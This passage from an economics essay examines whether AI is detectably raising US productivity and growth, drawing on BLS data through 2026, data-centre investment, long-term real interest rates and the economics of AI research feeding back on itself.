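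Those who expect a large delayed effect would need to say in advance how they will measure AI's spread, what level of use should be enough to raise growth, and by how much. With a 45 percent gain and the 20-year curve, for example, growth should be about 2.5 percentage points higher within ten years of 10 percent adoption. If it isn't, they should lower their estimate of the gain instead of assuming a longer delay. They can also name earlier signs in advance. In the 1920s, capital productivity rose most in the industries that had electrified most, so productivity should rise more in industries that use AI intensively, even while the national figures are flat.

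According to the J-curve, official figures can understate productivity growth only while investment in AI is growing faster than the stock of AI capital. Once investment grows more slowly than the stock, measured productivity growth should exceed true growth, and hidden investment could no longer explain disappointing figures.

Supporters of business as usual also need to name a growth rate and a duration that would count against their view, such as growth that stays above 3.5 percent after most firms have finished adopting AI. Otherwise, their view is as hard to refute as the one they criticise, because they can dismiss a few years of fast growth as a level effect. The revival of the 1990s turned out to be a level effect, and such an effect could be large and last for two decades.

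AI's rapid spread may weaken the comparison with electricity. Economists raised the same objection about computers, and David gave two answers. First, he argued that computers had not spread much faster than electricity by the right measure. The share of factory power from motors driving individual tools and machines grew by 26.2 percent a year between 1899 and 1914, and the computer's share of equipment services grew by 26.4 percent a year between 1979 and 1997. Second, he argued that the pace depends mainly on how hard it is to change everything around the new technology, not on how quickly its price falls.

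The second answer partly applies to AI. People can start using a chatbot in minutes, far less time than it takes to rewire a factory, because they already own the phone or computer it runs on. But a hospital that wants AI to do more than write up notes must change its procedures, its training and its rules on who is responsible for mistakes. The delay should be much shorter in companies that were digital from the start. Baily and colleagues note that early AI spread mainly in such firms, where it required little reorganisation.

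Past delays have also become shorter, from 80 years or more for steam to about 40 for electricity and about 25 from the microprocessor to the revival of the 1990s. Three cases are too few to extrapolate from, but they give no reason to assume that AI will need 40 years. If AI went from 10 to 90 percent adoption in ten years instead of 20, every figure for added growth in the diffusion table would double. The larger gain would add 0.9 percentage points a year at 5 percent adoption and almost 5 points a year at 50 percent adoption, less than seven years later. Anyone who expects a transformation because AI is spreading rapidly should therefore also expect to see it in the growth figures sooner.

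## Do the productivity figures up to 2026 show a break?

US labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that growth over the previous twelve months was 2.1 percent. Since the current business cycle began at the end of 2019, growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year, against 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives an average of 2.1 percent since 1947. Productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but at about its normal post-war rate.

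The next table adds TFP from BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), published in March. The BLS averages growth over whole business cycles, which splits the 1995–2005 revival between the first two rows and puts the 2010s within the third.

| Period | Labour productivity, growth per year | TFP, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
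| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 alone | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 alone | 2.2% | 0.8% |

In November the BLS raised its estimates of labour productivity growth to 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). TFP growth was 1.6 percent in 2023, according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), and had halved by 2025, while AI use was spreading. This counts against crediting AI with the pickup in labour productivity.

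### The take-off claim

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve, wrote in the Financial Times that AI's gains had begun to appear in the national data. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* summarises his case. He estimated productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade. The BLS had cut its estimate of job growth by about 403,000, while he put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7 percent, so fewer workers seemed to be producing more. He argued that the economy was leaving the J-curve's investment phase for a "harvest phase". He acknowledged that the data are noisy and that confirming a trend takes several quarters. Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

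The first official estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth, published on 20 February, was only 1.4 percent, partly because of a government shutdown. The Economist, in an article republished by Mint, used that figure and total hours worked to estimate that productivity grew about 1.9 percent in 2025. It added that wide gaps between output growth and employment growth are common, with a gap of at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

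The weak fourth quarter explains less of the disagreement than it seems to. Growing at an annual rate of 1.4 percent instead of 3.7 percent for one quarter leaves output about 0.6 percent lower at the end of the year. This lowers growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 by about 0.6 percentage points, but lowers average growth for 2025 by only about 0.15 points, because output is lower in just one of the four quarters.

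Official estimates have since fallen between Brynjolfsson's and The Economist's. In March the BLS put average growth in 2025 at 2.1 percent, and growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.5 percent, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). November's figure of 2.3 percent is exactly halfway between the two earlier estimates. Brynjolfsson was right that lower employment would push productivity up. In March the BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised productivity growth. But growth in 2025 was still almost a point slower than in 2024, which is not what we would expect at the start of a take-off.

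Productivity can also rise for a while because people and machines work harder. A delivery firm whose vans are suddenly full delivers more parcels per hour with the same technology. On a San Francisco Fed measure that removes this effect, labour productivity rose by only 0.2 percent in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Unadjusted growth over the same year was 2.5 percent, so the adjustment removes nearly all of it. Delo gives 1.8 percent for unadjusted growth, but that is the annualised rate for one quarter.

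That is a very large adjustment for a single year, and economists can only estimate how intensively people and machines work. The Economist describes the San Francisco Fed's research differently, as removing the effect of investment, though it too reports underlying gains close to zero. The measure is a good reason not to treat 2025 as a breakthrough, but it is weak evidence that productivity stood still. Mary Daly, the San Francisco Fed's president, took a similar position in February. According to CNA's *Fed must dig deep on AI impact to make right rate calls*, she said most studies of the whole economy found limited evidence of a significant AI effect, possibly because it was too early.

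### Did the pickup come before AI?

Four economists at the Federal Reserve Board conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth appear small so far. Their staff paper was published in November 2026, with most of the analysis completed by June. They think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably reflects factors that were at work before generative AI spread, but they consider large and persistent productivity effects from AI likely in the long run.

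The timing only partly supports their conclusion. According to FRED, labour productivity grew 2.0 percent in 2021, fell 1.6 percent in 2022, and then grew 2.3 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025. The six-year average of 2.2 percent implies growth of a little over 5 percent in 2020. Growth therefore averaged about 1.9 percent a year from 2020 to 2022 and 2.5 percent from 2023 to 2025. Roughly 70 percent of the growth above the old rate of 1.5 percent a year came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

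The pandemic also makes the early years hard to interpret. When shops and restaurants closed in 2020, younger and less educated workers were the most likely to lose their jobs, so the average remaining worker was more skilled. The BLS index of labour composition, which tracks this, rose by 2.8 percent that year, compared with about 0.5 percent in a typical year. It fell by 0.8 percent in 2021.

The staff paper's argument is more convincing if it is based on how little people used AI. Between 2023 and 2025, productivity grew fastest in 2024, when people used AI in only about 4 percent of working hours. Other changes may have mattered more, including some that raise average productivity without making anyone more productive. The Economist mentions a sharp fall in temporary employment and tighter immigration policy, which removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour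 is relatively low.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that AI had perhaps added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019. By his figures, productivity had grown 2.1 percent a year over that period. After six and a half years at that rate, productivity would be about 4 percent higher than if it had grown 1.5 percent a year, so AI would account for roughly an eighth of the difference.

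Furman thinks most firms have not yet used AI on a large scale. Some have become less productive because they employ people to work out how to use it and have not yet benefited, while perhaps a tenth have already made large gains. He expects the others to follow. His preferred forecast is a lasting rise in productivity growth from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, well below the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. But growth since 2019 has already averaged more than 2 percent, and he estimates that AI caused little of the increase from 1.5 percent.

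Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more sceptical in the same article. He said that labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 had not come from TFP, and that TFP was falling in 2026. But according to the BLS, TFP contributed half of the 3.0 percent growth in 2024 and more than a third of growth in 2025. He made the remark about 2026 before the BLS raised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4 to 2.1 percent and reported the strong third quarter.

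### Estimating AI's contribution from hours of use

Instead of starting with national productivity and trying to rule out other causes, economists can start with AI use and add up the gains. The simplest calculation is:

AI's contribution to growth = rise in the share of working hours that involve AI × productivity gain in those hours

The Economist estimated how much generative AI contributed to productivity growth in the United States. The share of working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent by mid-2025, and a review of studies in real workplaces found average productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent. Multiplying the 1.6-point rise by those gains suggests that AI would have added about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the year.

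This would explain about a fifth to two-fifths of the 1.3-point gap between 2.7 and 1.4 percent in Brynjolfsson's comparison. For AI to explain the whole gap, the share of hours involving AI would have had to rise in a year by more than 4 percentage points with a 30 percent gain, or by almost 9 with a 15 percent gain.

The formula uses the *rise* in hours because using AI raises the level of productivity once, so steady use adds nothing further to growth. The total gain so far is 5.7 percent multiplied by 15 to 30 percent, or 0.9 to 1.7 percent. That is two to three times Furman's estimate of half a point, even though his estimate runs to 2026.

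The Economist thinks its own figure is almost certainly too high. The calculation assumes that workers turn all the time they save into equally valuable work, and some don't. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may go home, or write a longer report that a colleague then has to check. The calculation also depends on using the right productivity gain. In one experiment, people using ChatGPT finished writing tasks in nearly 40 percent less time. Cutting a task from 100 minutes to 60 raises output per hour by 67 percent, but only for that kind of task, and few jobs consist entirely of writing.

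The estimate could be too low for two reasons. It counts the hours people spend using AI, so it works badly for software agents that keep working for hours after a person instructs them. It also leaves out gains from reorganising whole businesses. Neither such agents nor such reorganisations seem to have been common when the surveys took place. Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and his colleagues found that executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. Even in early 2026, only about 10 percent of American workers used AI at work every day, according to the Chinese financial news site JRJ's account of the Fed staff paper.

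### Building AI is not the same as using it

A data centre counts towards GDP while builders are putting it up, whether or not it later makes anyone more productive. Investment in AI can therefore raise growth even if nobody finds a good use for the technology. How much it raises growth depends on where the equipment comes from:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

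Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on imported chips and other equipment. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $75 million, so GDP rises by only $25 million. The imported equipment adds to the GDP of the countries that made it.

Much of the disagreement about AI's part in recent growth comes from whether economists subtract these imports. Furman, who did not deduct imported equipment, calculated that data centres and related investment accounted for some 90 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. The consultancy Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026). GDP grew by 2.2 percent that year, so by that estimate AI investment provided about a seventh of the growth.

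AI investment's share of growth is also higher in the first half of 2025 because the same contribution makes up a larger share when the rest of the economy is weak. The following illustration starts with AI investment contributing 1.1 percentage points to growth before imports are subtracted.

| Treatment of imports | Total growth | AI investment's contribution | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
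| None deducted | 1.2% | 1.10 points | 92% |
| Half imported | 1.2% | 0.55 points | 46% |
| Three-quarters imported | 1.2% | 0.28 points | 23% |
| Three-quarters imported | 2.2% | 0.28 points | 13% |

Economists also disagree about the import share. Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of data-centre spending goes on imports, according to JRJ. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, assumes 75 percent for the additional spending. He puts the share at about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction.

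Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment began to rise above its earlier trend in mid-2024. By the third quarter of 2026, the excess equalled 1.3 percent of GDP, and roughly three-quarters of it went to imports. In the simulation, the boom left GDP about 0.3 percent higher. Spread over a little more than two years, that is less than 0.15 percentage points of growth a year, or under a tenth of total growth. When Furman added the rise in AI companies' share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend by making them richer, the effect on GDP grew to about 0.6 percent.

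These are effects on demand, and in an economy close to full employment, extra demand in one place partly displaces spending elsewhere. In the model, the Federal Reserve responds by raising interest rates, which discourages investment such as housebuilding. Actual private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Furman left any productivity gains from AI out of the simulation. He believes these gains have started, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

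Building data centres can raise labour productivity as well as GDP, because it gives the economy more capital per hour worked. Very little of this effect had appeared in official data by 2024, the latest year with detailed BLS figures. Information-processing equipment contributed 0.1 percentage points to labour productivity growth that year, compared with 0.5 points a year in the 1990s. The stock of computers and related equipment grew by 5.0 percent in 2024, compared with 28.6 percent a year in the 1990s. The recent productivity pickup therefore lacked the surge in computing capital that came with the 1990s revival, at least in its first two years. Software and research contributed more in 2024 than in the 1990s, but firms had been increasing their investment in both since before ChatGPT was released.

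Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better guide than labour productivity to the gains from using AI, because it excludes growth that comes from more capital. TFP grew by 0.8 percent in 2025, slightly below its annual average of 0.9 percent since 1987.

The investment boom also casts doubt on Brynjolfsson's harvest, which requires AI investment to grow more slowly than the stock of AI capital. In 2025 companies announced more than $1 trillion of new data-centre investment, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. If the firms that use AI increased their hidden investments at anything like that pace, the harvest had not begun, and true productivity growth in 2025 was higher than the official figure. But data centres belong mostly to the companies that supply AI, and nobody has comparable figures for what its users spend on training and reorganisation.

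### Testing for a break

Even without knowing the cause, we can ask whether growth has risen by more than chance would explain. With *n* quarters of data and a standard deviation of *s* for quarterly growth, the test statistic is:

*z* = rise in average growth × √*n* / *s*

A one-sided test at the 5 percent level requires a *z* of at least 1.645 to establish a break. If growth is 1 point faster for 12 quarters and *s* is 3 points, *z* is 1 × √12 / 3, or about 1.15, so three years of faster growth would not be enough.

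The actual data give similar results. Growth averaged 2.6 percent from 2023 through 2025, using the November revisions for 2024 and 2025. Growth in the first three quarters of 2026 was 0.8, 2.1 and 3.6 percent, which lowers the average since the start of 2023 to about 2.5 percent. The last column uses a standard deviation of 2.53, Kahn and Rich's figure for the years after 1995, in case quarterly growth is now less noisy.

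| Comparison | Rise | Quarters | *z* if *s* = 3 | *z* if *s* = 2.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson's 2.7% for 2025, against 1.4% | 1.3 points | 4 | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| 2.6% in 2023–2025, against 1.5% | 1.1 points | 12 | 1.27 | 1.51 |
| 2.5% from 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, against 1.5% | 1.0 point | 15 | 1.29 | 1.53 |
| 2.2% since the end of 2019, against 1.5% | 0.7 points | 27 | 1.21 | 1.44 |
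| 2.5% from 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, against 2.1% since 1947 | 0.4 points | 15 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

None of these comparisons reaches 1.645. A *z* of 1.29 or higher would occur about 10 percent of the time without any change in the trend, so the pickup is suggestive. But the test overstates the evidence for a change, because it treats the old average as exactly known and because economists chose 2023 as the starting point after seeing that growth had improved. Growth since then differs little from the average since 1947. If growth stayed one percentage point above 1.5 percent, with *s* at 3, the test would detect the change around the end of 2028.

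Revisions could change the answer before then. The BLS first put productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8 percent and cut it to 0.3 percent in June, as Quartz (2026) reported, but by September the figure was back at 0.8 percent. Growth also varies so much between quarters that a single quarter is weak evidence of a new era. In August 2026, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) showed growth of 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8 percent two quarters later.

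Pay doesn't confirm a change in trend either. In Kahn and Rich's model, a rise in hourly pay alongside productivity is a sign of a higher trend, but real hourly pay rose by only 1.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half as much as productivity. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune. If AI is causing pay to lag behind productivity, weak pay is no longer evidence against a higher trend. But labour's share had been falling for decades before generative AI, so this is only a possibility.

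The figures can detect explosive growth. Even one year of 10 percent productivity growth would have been 8.5 points above the old rate, giving a *z* of 5.7. No such jump had occurred in the United States by the third quarter of 2026.

The figures can't distinguish the three hypotheses about AI from one another or from no effect. With 15 quarters of data, average growth has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If AI had begun to affect the economy in 2023, and growth would otherwise have been 2 percent, growth would have averaged about 3 percent with either a 10 percent level effect spread over ten years or a lasting rise to 3 percent. On the accelerating path described earlier, it would have averaged about 2.5 percent over the first four years. The observed average of 2.5 percent is within one standard error of all three, and of the 2 percent expected without AI.

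## Can markets, investment or research output reveal a change before GDP does?

Productivity figures record faster growth only after it has happened, but people who expect a boom act earlier. Savers may spend more now, companies may build for customers they don't have yet, and AI developers may find that their own systems are speeding up research. Economists have looked for these signs in long-term interest rates, corporate investment and AI research.

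### Long-term real interest rates

A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. The Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, connects it to expected growth:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. ρ (rho) measures impatience, and θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

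Suppose ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1. If people expect growth of 2 percent, the real interest rate is 1 + 2, or 3 percent. If they come to expect 10 percent, it rises to 11 percent. At the old rate, someone who lends $100 gets back $103 a year later, but by then she expects to be 10 percent richer, so each dollar will be worth about 9 percent less to her. She would rather spend the money now. Others think the same way, so people save less and borrow more until the rate is high enough to make lending worthwhile again. Economists usually put θ between 0.5 and 5, so the same change in expected growth could raise the rate by 4 to 40 percentage points.

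The yield on a long-term bond is roughly the average of the interest rates people expect over its life, so it should rise as soon as investors foresee a boom. If everyone expected growth of 2 percent for ten years and 10 percent for the following twenty, the real yield on a 30-year bond would immediately jump from 3 to 8.3 percent.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using real rates in this way to forecast transformative AI, which they define as AI that either raises world growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. Both prospects should push rates up, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon. A high rate alone would therefore not show which outcome investors expected.

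To check that growth and interest rates move together, Chow and colleagues used government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields are real rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to come before faster GDP growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But the US bond data start in 1999 and the study period ends in 2022, so the US data cover only two separate decades. The researchers also found the relationship in forecasts from 89 countries, but they dropped cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. Their evidence supports the rule for ordinary changes in growth, and an increase of 8 percentage points would be far outside that range.

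*AGI and the EMH*, the blog post that the paper grew out of, reported that real interest rates were low. The US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7 percent in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 percent. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4 percent. Chow and colleagues thought rates were low either because transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or because markets were badly underestimating it.

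Low rates are weaker evidence against a boom if investors consider it only a possibility. The next table uses the same 30-year bond, with ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1. Growth either stays at 2 percent or rises to 10 percent after ten years.

| Probability investors give the boom | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

By the thirtieth year, the boom would make people about five times as rich as they would otherwise be, so a dollar would be worth only a fifth as much to them. Investors therefore price the bond mostly for the case where growth stays ordinary. A one-in-ten chance of the boom raises the rate by 0.3 points, which normal market movements could easily hide. The low rates of 2022 show that investors were not confident of a boom, but investors could still have thought it had a modest chance.

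### Why rates might not rise

The Ramsey rule assumes that richer people value an extra dollar less, which need not hold if growth brings new products. Someone might save today to buy, in 2045, a medical treatment that doesn't exist yet. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that "economic growth" is not one thing. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates, and that growth wouldn't affect rates if people cared only about their income relative to everyone else's.

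Average growth also doesn't show how individuals fare. A worker who expects AI to make the country rich but take her job has good reason to save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model with different kinds of households in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds the opposite. In his model, a household's share of the income from AI depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and competition for that income raises interest rates substantially beforehand. Because the two models give opposite results, interest rates are not a simple gauge of expected growth.

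The belief that a boom is coming may also be too rare to affect prices. A few traders who were certain of it could borrow at today's long-term rates and invest the money elsewhere, but they might wait many years to be proved right, and they could borrow very little compared with the size of government bond markets.

Studies of how bonds react to AI news don't settle whether markets can reveal a change before GDP does. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that US yields fell around the release of new AI models, most of them proprietary. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models that anyone can download and modify, and found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after the two kinds of release, so the combined effect may be small.

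*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the US 30-year real yield had reached 2.7 percent by May 2026. That is 1.1 points higher than at the end of 2022. In the illustration above, a rise that large would require investors to go from ruling out the boom to giving it about a one-in-three chance. But something other than AI can clearly move the yield that far, because it rose by even more between March and December 2022, from below zero to 1.6 percent, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that period.

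Government borrowing is one possible explanation for the rise in interest rates. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, argues that the rise isn't purely a result of large US deficits and the AI boom there, because markets in Europe and Australia show a similar pattern. AI could still be a cause, since it could raise expected growth everywhere. The boom could also raise rates without anyone expecting faster growth. The IMF (2025) warned that heavy investment in technology, together with spending by people whose shares had risen in value, could push up the interest rate at which an economy neither overheats nor slows.

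### What companies are spending

Companies that build data centres risk far more money on their forecasts than survey respondents do. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at Wharton, and Jonathan Wachter of the investment firm Point72 asked how productive AI would have to become to justify the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending of the five firms | Compared with US GDP |
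|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2023 | $150 billion | 0.5% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s. The comparison with GDP is approximate because the firms also build abroad. None of the firms had given formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's figure from contracts, leases and revenue targets.

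Their model has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. A firm in the AI sector keeps adding capital until one more dollar of it earns just enough to cover depreciation of 25 percent a year and a 15 percent return. If the sector becomes more productive, each dollar of capital earns more, so the firm expands. In the model, the capital it wants rises in proportion to productivity. The growth of the capital stock therefore shows how much firms expect productivity to rise.

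Before the boom, the firms spent $155 billion a year, which Wachter and Wachter treat as just enough to replace worn-out equipment. At 25 percent depreciation, that implies a capital stock of 155/0.25, or $620 billion. From 2024 through 2027, they spend $2,452 billion. If productivity rises by a factor *m*, this has to cover one year's depreciation on the old stock, the expansion, and three years' depreciation on the larger stock:

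2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75*m*)

The solution is *m* = 2.69, so the firms are behaving as if the AI sector had become about 2.7 times as productive. The equation assumes they expand all at once in 2024, which may make 2.7 too low. Adding up the actual spending year by year, with the same depreciation, gives a capital stock 3.5 times its old size by the end of 2027.

The AI sector produced only about 3 percent of output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as productive adds about 5 percent to GDP. Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more booms of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50 percent chance.

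| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed probability | GDP added by 2030 | Average per year, without compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 0.8 points |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 2.8 points |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 8.3 points |

Only the first row comes from the investment figures. The larger gains follow from an assumption, because Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. The 5 percent is about eight times Acemoglu's estimate for a whole decade, but it is well within the range that most economists expect. It is also a level effect that would be complete after seven years. Under the earlier detection formula, it would take more than 20 years of productivity figures to confirm a gain of 0.8 points a year. The largest investment boom in decades is therefore compatible with growth that looks normal.

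The estimate for the years after 2030 uses the stock market. The companies in the S&P 500 index paid dividends of about 1 percent of their share prices in May 2026. If investors want a real return of about 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by 7 percent a year, which in the model means a 4 percent chance each year of another AI boom. This step is much less secure because it attributes all expected dividend growth to AI and assumes that 5 points of the 8 percent return are a reward for the risk of owning shares. If investors accepted 3 points instead, the implied growth would be below 5 percent.

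The same model could explain why interest rates have not risen more. Booms arrive rarely and unpredictably, so cautious people keep saving in case none comes. With moderate aversion to risk, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point even in the long run, when AI dominates the economy, while the extra return that investors demand on shares rises by about 3 percentage points. If the model is right, bond yields are a poor measure of whether investors expect an AI boom.

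### What if the companies are wrong?

The calculation shows what managers believe, and they have been wrong before. In the late 1990s, telecommunications firms laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Wachter and Wachter say in slides for a May 2026 talk that the investment will be "the largest capital misallocation in history" if the boom fails to materialise.

Companies can collectively invest too much even if each one's forecast is reasonable. If five firms each see a good chance of winning most of the market, each may build enough to serve most of it, and together they build several times what customers will buy. Wachter and Wachter tested this by assuming each firm expected to be the only survivor. The implied increase in productivity ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so each firm's spending still implies a large boom. But some of the capacity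 they build would go to waste, and GDP would rise by less.

The estimate covers only the five firms. Adding xAI and several specialist data-centre companies would raise it, but some of the spending may be preparation for advances that haven't happened yet, which would lower it.

The model also measures what AI suppliers expect to sell, which can differ from what their customers gain. It holds the output of the rest of the economy constant. If businesses cut spending on other software to pay for AI, or advertisers move their budgets between kinds of websites, the AI sector can grow as planned while GDP rises by less than 5 percent.

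### AI that improves AI

The third measure concerns the technology itself. If AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, progress could speed up further progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out when this would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps getting faster without any increase in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. Tom Cunningham also collected the growth forecasts cited at the beginning.

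The feedback starts with better algorithms, which let developers train a more capable model with the same computing power. The more capable model then helps to find still better algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to better algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

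They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In the past, a 1 percent increase in effective computing power has raised the score by about 0.065 points, which makes the last term 6.5 in their units. The middle term must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

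No one has directly measured how much productivity rises with each point on the index. Studies in early 2025 found no clear benefit from AI. The index had risen 16 points by the time engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) − 1, or 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in a separate survey reported being only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

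With 9 percent, the product of the three terms is 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.59. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms then leads to a further 0.59 percent, then 0.34 percent, and so on. The feedback dies out, and the total improvement is about 2.4 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. The first half of that conclusion is fragile because the threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and their paper cites estimates from 2.5 to 10 times a year. In the next table, research inputs triple every year.

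| Algorithmic efficiency multiplies each year by | Required gain in research productivity per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 18% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 3.5 | 13% |
| 10 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, 9 percent would be enough. But research inputs may have grown more than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold again.

The 9 percent is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points and none from the first eight, each of the last eight would have been worth 19 percent. Two figures from companies describing their own products give some evidence that AI's contribution is rising. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding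 models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

In a July note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The speed of AI progress would not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* presents a similar model with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When this number is above one, each improvement leads to a larger improvement in the next generation of models. The number can pass one before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while it is below one, for example because companies are buying far more chips.

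### Faster AI research without faster growth

Even a real acceleration in AI research might not reach the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce goods and services. AI can speed up its own improvement with narrow capabilities alone. It may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster or proving theorems, and much more slowly at running a construction site, where it has little data to learn from. If algorithms improved twice as fast but each improvement did half as much for broad capabilities, AI would become useful to the wider economy no faster than before.

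The acceleration could also stall within AI research. If AI can improve only some of the processes needed to train a model, the others limit further gains, and progress speeds up only briefly. A limited supply of chips, or of the computing power needed for experiments, could have the same effect.

Funding can also let AI research grow independently of GDP. More capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power and better models. An AI company can repeat this cycle many times while it is still small compared with the economy. But Cunningham and colleagues note that most of these companies' spending depends on outside investors, so the cycle could weaken if investors lost confidence.

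### Which signal would come first?

The three measures differ in how much warning they could give and in how they could go wrong.

| Measure | How early it could move | Possible false alarm | How it could miss a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term real rates | Ten years or more before growth | Government borrowing, heavy investment, fear of extinction | Few investors believe in it, or risk makes people save |
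| Corporate investment | A few years before growth | A bubble, or a race for the same customers | Better algorithms reduce the need for new data centres |
| Feedback in AI research | Before broad capabilities improve, with an unknown delay | Only narrow capabilities accelerate | AI companies don't publish the necessary data |

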